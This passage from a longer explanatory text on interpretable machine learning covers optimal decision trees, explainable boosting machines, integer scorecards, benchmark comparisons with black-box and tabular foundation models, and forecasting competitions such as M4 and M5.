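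1. The upper bound is the R of a single leaf that gives the group's majority answer. The lower bound is the price of one leaf plus the errors that no tree can avoid, which occur when two cases have identical records but different outcomes.
2. GOSDT tries each column as a split. This creates two smaller groups with bounds of their own, and adding these gives bounds for the split.
3. Whenever the bounds of a small group tighten, GOSDT updates the bounds of every larger group that contains it. It discards a split as soon as the split's lower bound is higher than an R that the program already knows how to reach.
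4. The search ends when the two bounds for the full set of cases meet. The result is then provably the best tree for the training data.

In the exclusive-or example, the bounds start at 0.01 and 0.51 and meet at 0.04. For an example where the bounds save substantial work, suppose GOSDT has already found a loan tree with an R of 0.15, and a split on account age produces two groups with lower bounds of 0.13 and 0.04. Every tree that begins with this split has an R of at least 0.17, so GOSDT can discard millions of trees without building them. GOSDT also identifies each group by the cases in it, which saves time. Asking about late payments and then debt ratio gives the same group of borrowers as asking in the opposite order, so GOSDT solves that problem only once. If the user stops the search early, the distance between the bounds shows how much better the best tree could still be.

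The proof covers only the training data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared the methods on 79 classification datasets and found that ordinary greedy trees of up to six levels predicted new cases slightly better than GOSDT's trees. The limit of 300 seconds for each final fit may have hurt GOSDT's results on the larger datasets, but the comparison still suggests that on typical data the main benefit of the longer search is a smaller tree, which is easier to read, and that large gains in accuracy like the one on Monk 2 are unusual.

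### Where to cut a continuous column

GOSDT accepts only yes-or-no columns, so an analyst must first turn a column such as debt ratio into questions like "is it above 35?". Guaranteeing the best tree requires a question for every gap between neighbouring values in the data. In *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (McTavish, Zhong and colleagues, 2021), this turned the 23 columns of a FICO credit dataset into 1,917 and the 9 columns of a Dutch dataset on reoffending into 53,890. With these full sets of questions and trees limited to five levels, GOSDT and a competing program, DL8.5, ran out of memory or failed to finish within 30 minutes on all seven datasets tested.

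One common shortcut drops every cut between neighbouring cases with the same outcome. When a tree uses more than one column, the best cut may be among those dropped. Lin and colleagues constructed a two-column dataset on which the best tree reaches a training accuracy of 93.5 per cent with all the cuts and 92.2 per cent with the shortcut.

McTavish and colleagues instead use a black box to choose the cuts. They first train boosted trees and collect the thresholds those trees use. Then they remove the least important threshold, retrain, and repeat until training performance drops. GOSDT searches only the thresholds that remain. It also uses the boosted trees as a target, and stops working on a group of cases once its subtree does about as well there as they did. Stopping early can worsen R only if the black box is wrong on some cases that the best tree would have gotten right, and by no more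 than the share of such cases.

With these guesses, GOSDT could fit trees to the COMPAS data, which cover defendants in Broward County, Florida, and whether they were arrested again within two years. On one split of the data, a search limited to three levels took half a second and gave a tree with 7 leaves and a test accuracy of 68.9 per cent. A search limited to five levels took 35 seconds and gave a tree with 9 leaves and 69.6 per cent accuracy. If the boosted trees are poor, they produce too few thresholds or too low a target, and the single tree loses accuracy.

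### Curves built in small steps

Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) apply the same care to additive models. Write y = 1 for a borrower who defaults and y = −1 for one who repays. For n borrowers, the fitting program tries to minimize

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ F(xᵢ)))

where F(x) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) is the log-odds of default. The first sum has one curve per column, and the second has a term for each selected pair of columns. The loss is small when F is high for borrowers who defaulted and low for those who repaid.

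All the curves start flat. The program calculates each borrower's residual, which is the actual outcome (1 for default, 0 otherwise) minus the predicted probability of default. It grows a very small tree that predicts the residuals from debt ratio alone, multiplies the tree's output by a low learning rate such as 0.01, and adds the result to the curve for debt ratio. It then recalculates the residuals and does the same for late payments, then account age, then debt ratio again, for thousands of rounds. Training stops when the error on held-out borrowers stops falling. All the trees for a column depend on that column alone, so they add up to a single curve that can be plotted.

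The small steps matter most when columns overlap. Suppose a table contains the same late-payment column twice by mistake, and late payers cost the bank $1,000 more than other borrowers. If the program took full steps, it would assign the whole $1,000 to the first copy and nothing to the second. With a learning rate of 0.01, it assigns $10 to the first copy, then 1 per cent of the remaining $990 to the second, and so on, until the first copy has about $503 and the second about $497.

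In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) compared the usual EBM, which updates the columns in turn, with a greedy version that always updates the column that reduces the error most. Both produce additive models, so any difference comes from the fitting. The greedy version's cross-entropy, the loss in the formula above, was only 0.5 per cent higher on the COMPAS data but 5.3 per cent higher on census records, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000. Among the 271 people in the census data whose race was recorded as "other", it was 19 per cent higher. Columns that matter mainly for a small group do little to reduce the overall error, so a greedy program tends to update them less often.

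Because curves alone cannot represent patterns like exclusive-or, the program looks for pairs of columns once it has fitted the curves. For each pair it cuts both columns once, which makes a two-by-two table, and checks how much of the remaining error the four cells can explain. With 30 columns there are 435 pairs to check. It keeps the best ones and fits their terms by boosting, as it did the curves. Suppose that the outcome follows exclusive-or nine times out of ten. The fitted model would have two flat curves and this pair term, in log-odds:

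| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | −2.2 | +2.2 |
| A = 1 | +2.2 | −2.2 |

A log-odds of 2.2 is a probability of 90 per cent. The method finds the pattern because it examines two columns together.

### Whole-number points

Many scorecards in medicine came from experts' judgement, or from logistic regression with the weights rounded to whole numbers. Rudin and colleagues illustrate the danger of rounding with a model whose weights are 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 and so on down to 0.05. Rounding turns these into 5, 6 and zeros. If a patient has twelve conditions with a weight of 0.25 each, the rounded model underestimates the log-odds by 3, and therefore the odds by a factor of about 20.

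The alternative is to search among whole-number models from the start. RiskSLIM, a program by Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, minimizes

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ s(xᵢ))) + C × (number of conditions with non-zero points)

where s(x) is a constant plus the patient's points. All the points must be small whole numbers, for example between −10 and 10. C is the price of a condition, as λ is the price of a leaf.

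Standard software for whole-number problems can handle straight lines but not the curved loss in this formula, so RiskSLIM replaces the curve with planes that touch it from below. The software finds the best scorecard for this approximation, then RiskSLIM computes that scorecard's true loss and adds a new plane there. The planes never rise above the true loss, so the approximation always gives a lower bound. Once the bound reaches the objective of the best scorecard found so far, no better one can exist. RiskSLIM also improves candidates by changing one point value at a time. The user can add conditions, such as a false-positive rate below 20 per cent, which are very hard to satisfy by rounding.

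An earlier program of this kind, SLIM, minimized the number of wrong answers instead of the logistic loss. Rudin and colleagues reprint this scorecard, which SLIM produced for obstructive sleep apnea. A patient with more than 1 point should have a diagnostic test.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | a further 2 |
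| Female | −6 |

A woman of 65 with hypertension and a body mass index of 32 has 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4 points and screens positive. The card reduces to two rules. A man screens positive if any of the conditions applies, and a woman screens positive if she meets at least two of these criteria: being 60 or over, having hypertension, and having a body mass index of at least 40. Few doctors could derive these rules from weights like 41.1 and −61.8.

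According to Rudin and colleagues, RiskSLIM can take up to an hour for a few thousand patients and tens of columns. That is slow for a doctor who wants to change a condition and try again. FasterRisk, which Jiachang Liu and colleagues published in 2022, gives up the proof of optimality to save time. It first finds a good model with few non-zero weights, which can be fractions. Then it swaps columns in and out to collect other models that are almost as good. Finally, it multiplies each model's weights by various constants before rounding them. For example, weights of 1.4, 0.6 and 0.4 round to 1, 1 and 0, which misrepresents all three. Multiplied by 5, they become exactly 7, 3 and 2, and the table that converts points into risks divides the total by 5 to compensate.

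### Whether people can still read the result

A tree with nine leaves or a card with five conditions is small enough to follow completely, but an EBM often is not. A hospital's model might have 30 curves and ten pair terms, so one prediction requires 40 look-ups and a sum. In Lipton's terms, the model is decomposable, because a doctor can inspect the curve for age by itself. But it is hardly simulatable, since people in the apartment experiments had trouble adding up even eight weights.

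Pair terms make even the separate parts harder to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives an example with hourly bike rentals. On working days, rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes, but on days off they have one broad peak around midday. A GAM without pair terms averages the two patterns into one curve that describes neither. Adding pair terms makes the model more accurate, but it spreads the effect of the hour over one curve and seven two-way surfaces, so no single plot shows it. The paper's solution is to draw one curve for working days and another for days off. On these data, this recovers 83 per cent of the accuracy gained by adding pair terms. In a study, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from such curves than from heat maps of pair terms, but the group was small and the comparison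 comes from the method's developers.

Correlated columns cause a problem that no choice of plot can solve. In the example with the duplicated late-payment column, the data determine only that the two effects add up to $1,000. A model with effects of $1,000 and $0 predicts exactly as well as one with $500 and $500, or one with $3,000 and −$2,000, in which the second copy of the column appears to make borrowers safer. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show that a less obvious overlap has similar consequences. They generated artificial data in which three columns directly affected the outcome, and one of these was nearly the square of a fourth column that had no direct effect. The neural additive models they fitted had a typical error of 0.528 with the three true causes as inputs and 0.539 with the fourth column in place of its near-square,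 a difference about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Someone who had only the second model would see a clear curve for a column that has no direct effect.

Different fitting programs can produce contradictory curves from the same data. Chang and colleagues fitted several kinds of GAM to the COMPAS data and obtained similar accuracy. The greedy version of the EBM showed almost no effect of race, while a GAM made of splines showed a strong one. The spline model also showed risk rising steeply with the length of a defendant's stay in jail, but a method that penalizes every jump in a curve gave a flat line. A regulator who saw only one of these models could reach the wrong conclusion about whether race mattered. Even when the curve for race is flat, the predictions may still reflect race, because a greedy program may have captured the same differences through a correlated column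 such as a postcode.

Outside knowledge can sometimes settle which curve to believe. In hospital data on intensive-care patients, the usual EBM showed a sudden drop in the risk of death when a measure of how well the lungs supply oxygen to the blood was exactly 332. Doctors seldom measure this in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The drop was therefore real, but it reflected how the hospital recorded data, not how lungs work. The spline model could not represent such a sharp change and distorted the curve for all values between 300 and 600. Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs partly for this reason. One of them, Rich Caruana, helped to develop EBMs, but the comparison also included artificial data with known true curves.

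Zhang and colleagues suggest giving experts several equally accurate models instead of one, so that they can see which effects appear in all of them. Rudin reports that programs can now list every sparse (small) tree whose accuracy is close to the best, which was not possible on the computers of 1984. A doctor who receives a hundred good trees learns more about the data than from any one of them, but needs more time to read them.

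## Benchmark comparisons on tabular data

A benchmark runs several methods on many datasets under the same rules and compares their errors on new cases. This tests whether the falling curve ranks model families correctly. It also estimates the gap on each dataset, but only roughly, because the best model tested may not be the best possible model of its kind.

Early comparisons reached different conclusions. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested rules that use a single column. On most of his 16 datasets, such a rule was only a few percentage points less accurate than a full decision tree. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that simple methods already achieve most of the possible improvement over guessing. He thought the small further gains of complex methods may disappear in use, because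 populations change, labels contain mistakes and the metric seldom matches what matters to the user. Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014), in *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?*, ran 179 classifiers on 121 datasets. The best, a random forest, averaged 94.1 per cent of the highest accuracy any classifier achieved on each dataset. This supports the A+ Breiman gave forests for prediction, but the average does not show how often an interpretable model came close.

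### Additive models against common alternatives

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned the models extensively and cross-validated the results, which took 68,500 model runs. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data, and call it a misconception that only black boxes can be highly accurate.

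The word "strict" limits the claim, since GAMs could match the black boxes on many datasets and still lose slightly on average, or badly on a few. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports that the comparison placed two GAMs, the EBM and IGANN, on the Pareto frontier of performance and interpretability. Mathias Kraus, a member of the team, had helped develop IGANN, which computes its curves with neural networks.

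*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers that compared the two kinds of model, covering 430 datasets. Neither kind was consistently better on the most commonly reported metrics. Neural networks tended to perform better on larger datasets and on those with more columns, although this advantage narrowed over time. However, boosted trees have usually predicted tabular data better than ordinary neural networks, so these results do not show that additive models match the best black-box models.

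Some evidence also suggests a trade-off among interpretable models. Traffic researchers scored models' interpretability by combining objective measures, such as the number of parameters, with subjective rankings. Intrinsically interpretable models with higher scores predicted worse, but the relationship did not hold among black boxes. The result fits the claim that enlarging a model can improve it.

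### Losses on individual datasets

Averages can hide very different results. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) used macro F1 to compare logistic regression and decision trees with several black-box models on seven datasets. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its cases that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions for that class that are right. Macro F1 averages these scores across classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

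| Dataset | Rows | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost | XGBoost's lead over the better interpretable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.657 | 0.716 | 0.015 |
| Customer churn | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.747 | 0.750 | 0.015 |
| Income | 48,842 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| Spam | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
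| Car evaluation | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.042 |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.838 | 0.942 | 0.098 |
| Gesture phase | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.596 | 0.638 | 0.190 |

XGBoost scores highest on every dataset, but its lead is more than ten times larger on the gesture data than on the credit data. Logistic regression beats the random forest on the credit data, so a bank that switched from logistic regression to a random forest because of Breiman's grades would have lost accuracy on similar data. A single decision tree also beats the random forest on the car and forest-cover data.

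The differences between rows roughly fit the theory of noisy outcomes. The credit, churn and income data record what people do or earn, which the columns only partly determine. The car data list every combination of six attributes, each graded by fixed rules, so they contain no noise. However, the three datasets with the largest leads are also the only ones with more than two classes, and seven datasets are too few to separate the two explanations. Logistic regression's score of 0.358 on the car data may also partly reflect how the categories were encoded.

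Neither of these interpretable models is a GAM, so the table probably overstates the gap. Koike (2026) measured how much of that gap a GAM can close on six datasets in *BAM*, using root-mean-square error (lower is better) for numerical outcomes and AUC for yes-or-no outcomes.

| Dataset | Metric | Linear model | EBM without pair terms | EBM with pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | error | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.462 |
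| Bike rentals | error | 141.9 | 99.8 | 49.4 |
| Wine quality | error | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.667 |
| Titanic survival | AUC | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.865 |
| Income | AUC | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.831 |

On bike rentals, where the effect of the hour depends on the type of day, adding pair terms halved the error of the explainable boosting machine (EBM). A single decision tree, with an error of 58.6, also did far better than the EBM without pair terms. On the yes-or-no outcomes, even the linear model was within 0.022 of the best EBM.

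### Interpretable methods against one another

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, the largest study of interpretable methods, compared 16 methods on 216 datasets, with nine tested on the 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and seven on the 79 with yes-or-no outcomes. It shows how much the choice among interpretable models matters, but not whether interpretability reduces accuracy, because it included no black-box models.

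The choice of method matters a great deal for numerical outcomes. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) ranked highest, followed by a group containing IGANN, sparse polynomial regression and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Linear models, decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods ranked lower. A comparison of scores instead of ranks showed no statistically clear difference between EBMs and symbolic regression. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did badly. The other methods' results overlapped too much to give a stable order.

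Koike's six datasets show the same contrast. A study that uses only linear regression to represent interpretable models will therefore tend to find a larger accuracy gap than one that includes EBMs, especially when the outcome is a number.

### Public leaderboards

*TabArena* (2025) is a public leaderboard that its maintainers update as new methods appear. It covers 51 datasets, of which 30 have yes-or-no outcomes, 8 have more than two classes and 13 have numerical outcomes. *Position* (2026) notes that it repeats the cross-validation on each dataset to reduce the role of chance. The leaderboard ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. If one method's rating is d points higher than another's, it should win on about

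1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the datasets. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. Elo ignores the size of a win, so the leaderboard also reports improvability, the percentage of a method's error that the best method on each dataset would remove, averaged over datasets. These were some of the results in June 2025, with several tuned versions of each method combined.

| Method | Elo | Improvability (%) |
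|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,569 | 6.4 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,532 | 8.3 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,446 | 9.1 |
| EBM | 1,292 | 14.4 |
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6 |

By these ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 80 per cent of datasets. The EBM should beat the default forest on about 84 per cent and the linear model on about 90 per cent. Combining several versions of each model makes little difference to the comparison between LightGBM and the EBM. With one tuned model of each kind, LightGBM should still beat the EBM on about 77 per cent of datasets.

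This is good evidence that black boxes have an advantage on average, but the typical loss from using an EBM is modest. If the best method on a yes-or-no dataset has an AUC of 0.900, its error, 1 − AUC, is 0.100. The EBM, with an improvability of 14.4 per cent, would then have an error of 0.100 / (1 − 0.144) = 0.117 and an AUC of 0.883. The same calculation gives 0.891 for LightGBM and 0.856 for the linear model. Moving from the linear model to the EBM therefore raises the AUC by more than three times as much as moving from the EBM to LightGBM.

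### Tabular foundation models

Since then, tabular foundation models, a new kind of black box, have taken over the top of the leaderboard. These are large neural networks trained in advance on a vast number of tables, usually artificial ones. In *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a program makes each table by drawing a random network of causes and effects, passing random values through it, and picking some points in the network as columns and another as the outcome. The model receives some rows with their outcomes and learns to predict the outcomes of the rest.

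A bank using the finished model gives it the records of past borrowers along with the new applicant's, and the model returns a prediction without changing its weights. The bank never gets a separate model of its own borrowers. Each prediction depends on the past records and on the model's weights, about 29 million in TabAbax, so it is even harder for a person to work through than a prediction from boosted trees.

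In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues listed 99 entries on the TabArena leaderboard. TabFM, a foundation model from Google, had an Elo of 1,781 and an improvability of 6.6 per cent. LightGBM was 25th with an Elo of 1,410, and XGBoost was 36th with 1,359. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports a later version of the leaderboard with 109 entries, in which one foundation model had an Elo of about 2,000.

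LightGBM's improvability had risen from 8.3 to 17.1 per cent, and XGBoost's from 9.1 to 17.8 per cent, because the best results had improved. A fall of about 10 per cent in the lowest error on a typical dataset would explain both increases. If the EBM's own results have not changed, the same fall would put its improvability at about 23 per cent and the linear model's at about 37. These estimates are rough, since averages over datasets do not scale exactly, but they show that any measured gap is provisional. Even on the datasets where the EBM matched or nearly matched the best known black box in 2025, a new black box may since have found a pattern that all the earlier methods missed.

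The advantage may be smaller for noisy outcomes. TabAbax's developers discard artificial tables whose outcome is too hard to predict from the columns. They acknowledge that many real datasets resemble the discarded ones, so the model may perform worse when the signal is weak. The theoretical case for expecting a simple model to be competitive is also strongest for these datasets.

TabArena's test cases also resemble its training cases more closely than a bank's future applicants resemble its past ones. *Beyond IID* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks for treating nearly all data as random draws from one population. It introduces BeyondArena, a collection of 142 datasets that includes temporal tests, in which a model must predict later cases, and grouped tests, in which it must predict cases from a hospital or country absent from the training data. Hoadley also used a temporal test, with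 samples from later years.

The foundation models have a smaller lead on BeyondArena, where Elo ratings imply that TabFM should beat LightGBM on about 67 per cent of datasets, compared with 89 per cent on TabArena. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a paper from the developers of another foundation model, reports that carefully tuned ordinary networks still do best on grouped, temporal and large datasets, although the developers' model matches the best alternatives on grouped and temporal data of up to 100,000 rows.

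These results compare black boxes with each other. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested interpretable models under a simulated change of population. It removed a quarter of the range of outcomes from the training data and tested the models on that quarter. EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN remained the best methods for numerical outcomes. Polynomial regression and decision trees fell in the ranking, while sparse linear models held up relatively well.

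### How to read a small gap

The same difference in AUC sounds much larger when reported as a relative reduction in ranking errors than when reported in percentage points. For example, if a black box has an AUC of 0.917 on a set of loans and a GAM has 0.900, the difference is 1.7 percentage points, but the black box makes 17 per cent fewer ranking errors (83 instead of 100 in a thousand pairs).

The difference could also be due to chance. If the test set contains 100 defaulters and 900 others, the margin of error on the difference is about ±0.025, assuming a correlation of 0.8 between the sampling errors of the two AUCs. With ten times as many people, it is about ±0.008. Using different training data adds variation. On the Titanic data, which cover only 712 passengers, pair terms raised the EBM's AUC by 0.008, while the standard deviation across Koike's five test samples was about 0.04.

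In a benchmark with few datasets, chance alone can make one method look better than another. If two methods are equally good, one of them will still win on at least 13 of 20 datasets about a quarter of the time. *OmniTabBench* (2026) uses a larger collection, with 1,815 datasets in one subset alone, and tracks how the ranks of eight models change as it adds datasets. With 1,815 independent datasets, chance would rarely move the share of wins by more than two or three percentage points. But a large collection can favour one family of methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* excluded artificial datasets partly because many of them came from physics equations, which would have favoured methods that can fit such formulas closely.

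Tuning also affects these comparisons. On TabArena, the EBM's rating rose from 1,202 with default settings to 1,236 with tuning and 1,292 when several tuned versions were combined, so comparing a tuned black box with a default EBM would exaggerate the gap. The range of permitted settings can matter more than the number of runs. The developers of IGANN reported that it could outperform EBMs, particularly on small datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that EBMs were often better and attributed the disagreement to the earlier study's settings, which did not allow EBMs any pair terms.

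Choices about tuning and data splits deserve particular attention when researchers test their own method. Koike trained his model ten times for each test and kept the version with the lowest training error, but did not tune the competing methods. Elhadri and colleagues compared their network with results copied from other papers, which had split the data differently. On the gesture data, their network had an accuracy of 0.665, against 0.655 for the best competitor. The competitor's results had a standard deviation of 0.144, so the comparison is almost no evidence of which is better.

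Models labelled interpretable can also be hard to interpret. Elhadri and colleagues call their network fully interpretable because its output is a weighted sum of learned features, each described by a short rule. On the forest-cover data, an average prediction uses 115 active features, each with a rule of about two conditions. The rules are also incomplete. In a selection from the income data, each rule covered between 24 and 82 per cent of the cases that strongly activated its feature. By the standard of simulatability, such a model is closer to the black boxes it is meant to compete with.

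### Which datasets are likely to have a gap

More rows and more columns both tend to favour complex models, which is consistent with theory and with the findings of the review of GAMs and neural networks. However, the gesture data have fewer than 10,000 rows and a very large gap, while the income data have almost 50,000 rows and a small one.

Interactions are a more direct sign. A bank can look for them by training a black-box model and checking how well a sum of separate curves reproduces its output. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) studies a version of this test.

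1. For each column, set every borrower's value to the same number, leave the other columns alone and average the black box's output. Repeating this for many numbers gives a curve, called a partial dependence plot.
2. Add up the curves to obtain an additive imitation of the black box.
3. On new cases, calculate the share of the variance in the black box's output that the imitation reproduces:

additive share = 1 − (mean squared difference between the two outputs) / (variance of the black box's output)

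If the share is 0.98, a GAM without pair terms can imitate the black box closely. If it is 0.60, the black box may depend heavily on interactions. Selbæk and Hammer prove that this sum is the best possible additive imitation when the columns are independent, which they rarely are in real data. On 13 real datasets, curves from other explanation methods exceeded the supposed maximum in 48 per cent of comparisons, so a low share can wrongly suggest that a GAM couldn't imitate the black box closely. Even when a low share is correct, it measures only how well the black box's output can be imitated. A GAM that fails to reproduce that output could still predict noisy defaults as well as the black box does.

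*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also examined which measurable properties of a dataset affect the performance of interpretable models. For numerical outcomes, non-linear relationships hurt linear models but had little effect on EBMs or symbolic regression. A high ratio of columns to rows hurt EBMs more than linear models. When one column was strongly correlated with the outcome, all the methods, including the simple ones, performed similarly. A random forest using properties like these explained 64 per cent of the variation in difficulty among datasets with numerical outcomes.

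For yes-or-no outcomes it explained only 28 per cent, and it could rarely predict which of two methods would do better. A bank predicting defaults therefore cannot tell from a summary of its data whether a scorecard will be good enough, and has to fit both kinds of model and compare them on later borrowers.

### Models that pass on the hard cases

A bank can use a hybrid model, which handles some applicants by simple rules and passes the rest to a black box. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) build such hybrids from trees whose leaves can answer yes, answer no or defer. The tree alone determines which cases are deferred, so even a deferred applicant can learn why. The other applicants get a complete explanation, because everyone on the same path receives the same answer. Post-hoc methods such as LIME do not guarantee this.

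The simplest of their methods grows an ordinary CART tree and then converts some of its leaves. Suppose that a loan tree has four leaves and that the bank has tested it and a black box on 1,000 borrowers. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Leaf | Borrowers | Tree's errors | Black box's errors | Errors avoided per borrower deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No late payments, low debt | 400 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
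| No late payments, high debt | 300 | 60 | 48 | 0.04 |
| Late payments, low debt | 200 | 70 | 40 | 0.15 |
| Late payments, high debt | 100 | 30 | 27 | 0.03 |

The tree alone misclassifies 18 per cent of borrowers and the black box 13.5 per cent. The bank sets a price λ for each borrower whose case it defers and defers a leaf if

(tree's errors − black box's errors) / (borrowers in the leaf) > λ

With λ = 0.1, the hybrid defers only borrowers with late payments and low debt to the black box. They make up 20 per cent of cases, and deferring them lowers the hybrid's error to 15 per cent, which removes two thirds of the difference in error between the tree and the black box. With λ = 0.035, the hybrid defers 50 per cent of cases and its error is 13.8 per cent. With λ = 0.01, it defers 60 per cent and is as accurate as the black box, and the tree still fully explains the other 40 per cent of decisions.

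These results trace a trade-off curve for one dataset, with measured quantities on both axes. The horizontal axis shows the share of people who get a full explanation, not how well they understand it. The method can also miss points on the curve. If the bank may defer at most 10 per cent of cases, its best choice is to defer only the smallest leaf, which gives an error of 17.7 per cent, but no value of λ produces that choice. Finding such solutions requires setting the limit directly and searching for the best combination of leaves to defer within it.

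Schwartz and colleagues expected the conversion method to be a weak baseline, because CART grows the tree without regard to where the black box is better. They also tested an exact search and a version of CART that accounts for deferral from the start. On 15 real datasets, the three methods' average errors were within 0.6 percentage points of each other. Differences were larger on several small datasets, up to 10.9 points, but no method was consistently ahead. The two more elaborate methods were clearly better on an artificial dataset in which the black box was much more accurate in some regions than in others.

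Hybrids reduce the loss of accuracy by giving fewer people an explanation. In the kidney system described earlier, the less certain cases accounted for most of the accuracy gap with XGBoost. In the loan example, the bank first defers borrowers with late payments and low debt to the black box. The tree is wrong about these borrowers 35 per cent of the time. An applicant refused by the black box would know only that the case had been too difficult for the tree.

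## Forecasting contests, clinical reviews and case histories

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin blames publishing habits in machine learning for researchers' unfair comparisons of their own methods with others. Reviewers often reject papers that report small gains, so researchers have a reason to leave out strong baselines or tune them badly.

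A contest removes much of this freedom. The organisers choose the data, the metric and the baselines, and they score every team on a test set with hidden outcomes. Each team works on its own method, so no method scores poorly because a competitor ran it badly. But when thousands of teams enter, the winner's score is partly due to luck. Most contests also reward only accuracy, so teams have no reason to submit a model that people can read.

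### From exponential smoothing to boosted trees

The longest-running contests are in forecasting, where Spyros Makridakis has organised a series known as the M competitions since the early 1980s. The usual baseline is exponential smoothing, which in its simplest form is

next forecast = α × (latest sales) + (1 − α) × (previous forecast)

With α = 0.3, a shop that expected to sell 6 units in a day but sold 10 will forecast 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2 for the next day. Other versions add similar formulas for trend and season. A person can calculate them all with a pocket calculator.

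The contests grew out of a dispute over a 1979 study by Makridakis and Michèle Hibon, which compared forecasting methods on 111 series and found that simple ones did as well as statistically sophisticated ones. *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, by the statistician Rob Hyndman, recounts that several members of the Royal Statistical Society refused to believe the result, and that one suggested Makridakis and Hibon lacked the skill to use the sophisticated methods properly. Makridakis responded with a contest on 1,001 series, in which other experts made the forecasts. The results, published in 1982, largely confirmed the earlier ones. *Forecasting by Extrapolation* (Armstrong, 1984) reviewed 25 years of research and concluded that more sophisticated methods had improved accuracy only negligibly.

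The third contest, M3, used 3,003 series. Theta, one of its two best methods, had a very complicated description, but Hyndman and a colleague later showed that the method was equivalent to averaging a straight line and a form of exponential smoothing. The only neural network in M3 did poorly. A later contest on 111 of the same series compared more than 60 algorithms, and none beat the original entrants. Hyndman points out that the longest of these series had 126 observations, far too few to fit a good network.

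These early results are weaker evidence against the trade-off than they look, because the "complex" methods that lost were mostly ARIMA models, which are linear formulas in past values and past errors. These formulas are hard for a layperson to derive but far simpler than a random forest or a deep network.

The M4 forecasting contest, held in 2018, used 100,000 time series. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*, none of the six entries that used only machine learning was as accurate as the organisers' benchmark, a combination of simple statistical methods, and only one beat a naive forecast. Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a hybrid method that was close to 10 per cent more accurate than the benchmark. Uber's *M4 Forecasting Competition* describes it as a mixture of hand-coded exponential smoothing formulas and a black-box recurrent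 neural network, which processes a series one step at a time. However, *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) reran part of M4 and found that simple machine-learning methods beat the statistical ones on the hourly series and came close to Smyl's result.

### Walmart's sales

M5, held in 2020, was the first of these contests in which pure machine learning clearly won. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes how 5,507 teams forecast Walmart's daily sales of 3,049 products in ten American stores. For three months the teams could submit forecasts for a 28-day period and see their scores on a public leaderboard. They then had to forecast the next 28 days without feedback, and only one set of forecasts per team counted.

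The error on each series was

√( mean squared forecast error over the 28 days / mean squared day-to-day change in past sales )

so a value of 1 means that the forecasts miss by about as much as sales usually move from one day to the next. The organisers weighted each series by its revenue. They also scored the forecasts at twelve levels, from a single product in one store up to the total for all ten stores.

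The best of the 24 benchmarks used exponential smoothing to forecast each product in each store, then added up the forecasts. Only 415 teams, or 7.5 per cent, beat it. If each team had picked the best forecasts it submitted, the figure would have been 12.2 per cent, so some teams submitted forecasts that beat the benchmark but chose others.

The winner, YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea, trained 220 boosted-tree models with LightGBM and forecast each series with the average of six of them. His error was 0.520, which is 22.4 per cent below that of exponential smoothing. Most of the other leading teams whose methods are known also used LightGBM, the team in third place averaged 43 neural networks, and nobody could work through any of these models by hand.

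The top 50 teams' forecasts of total sales were on average 40 per cent more accurate than exponential smoothing, but their forecasts for individual products were about 3 per cent more accurate.

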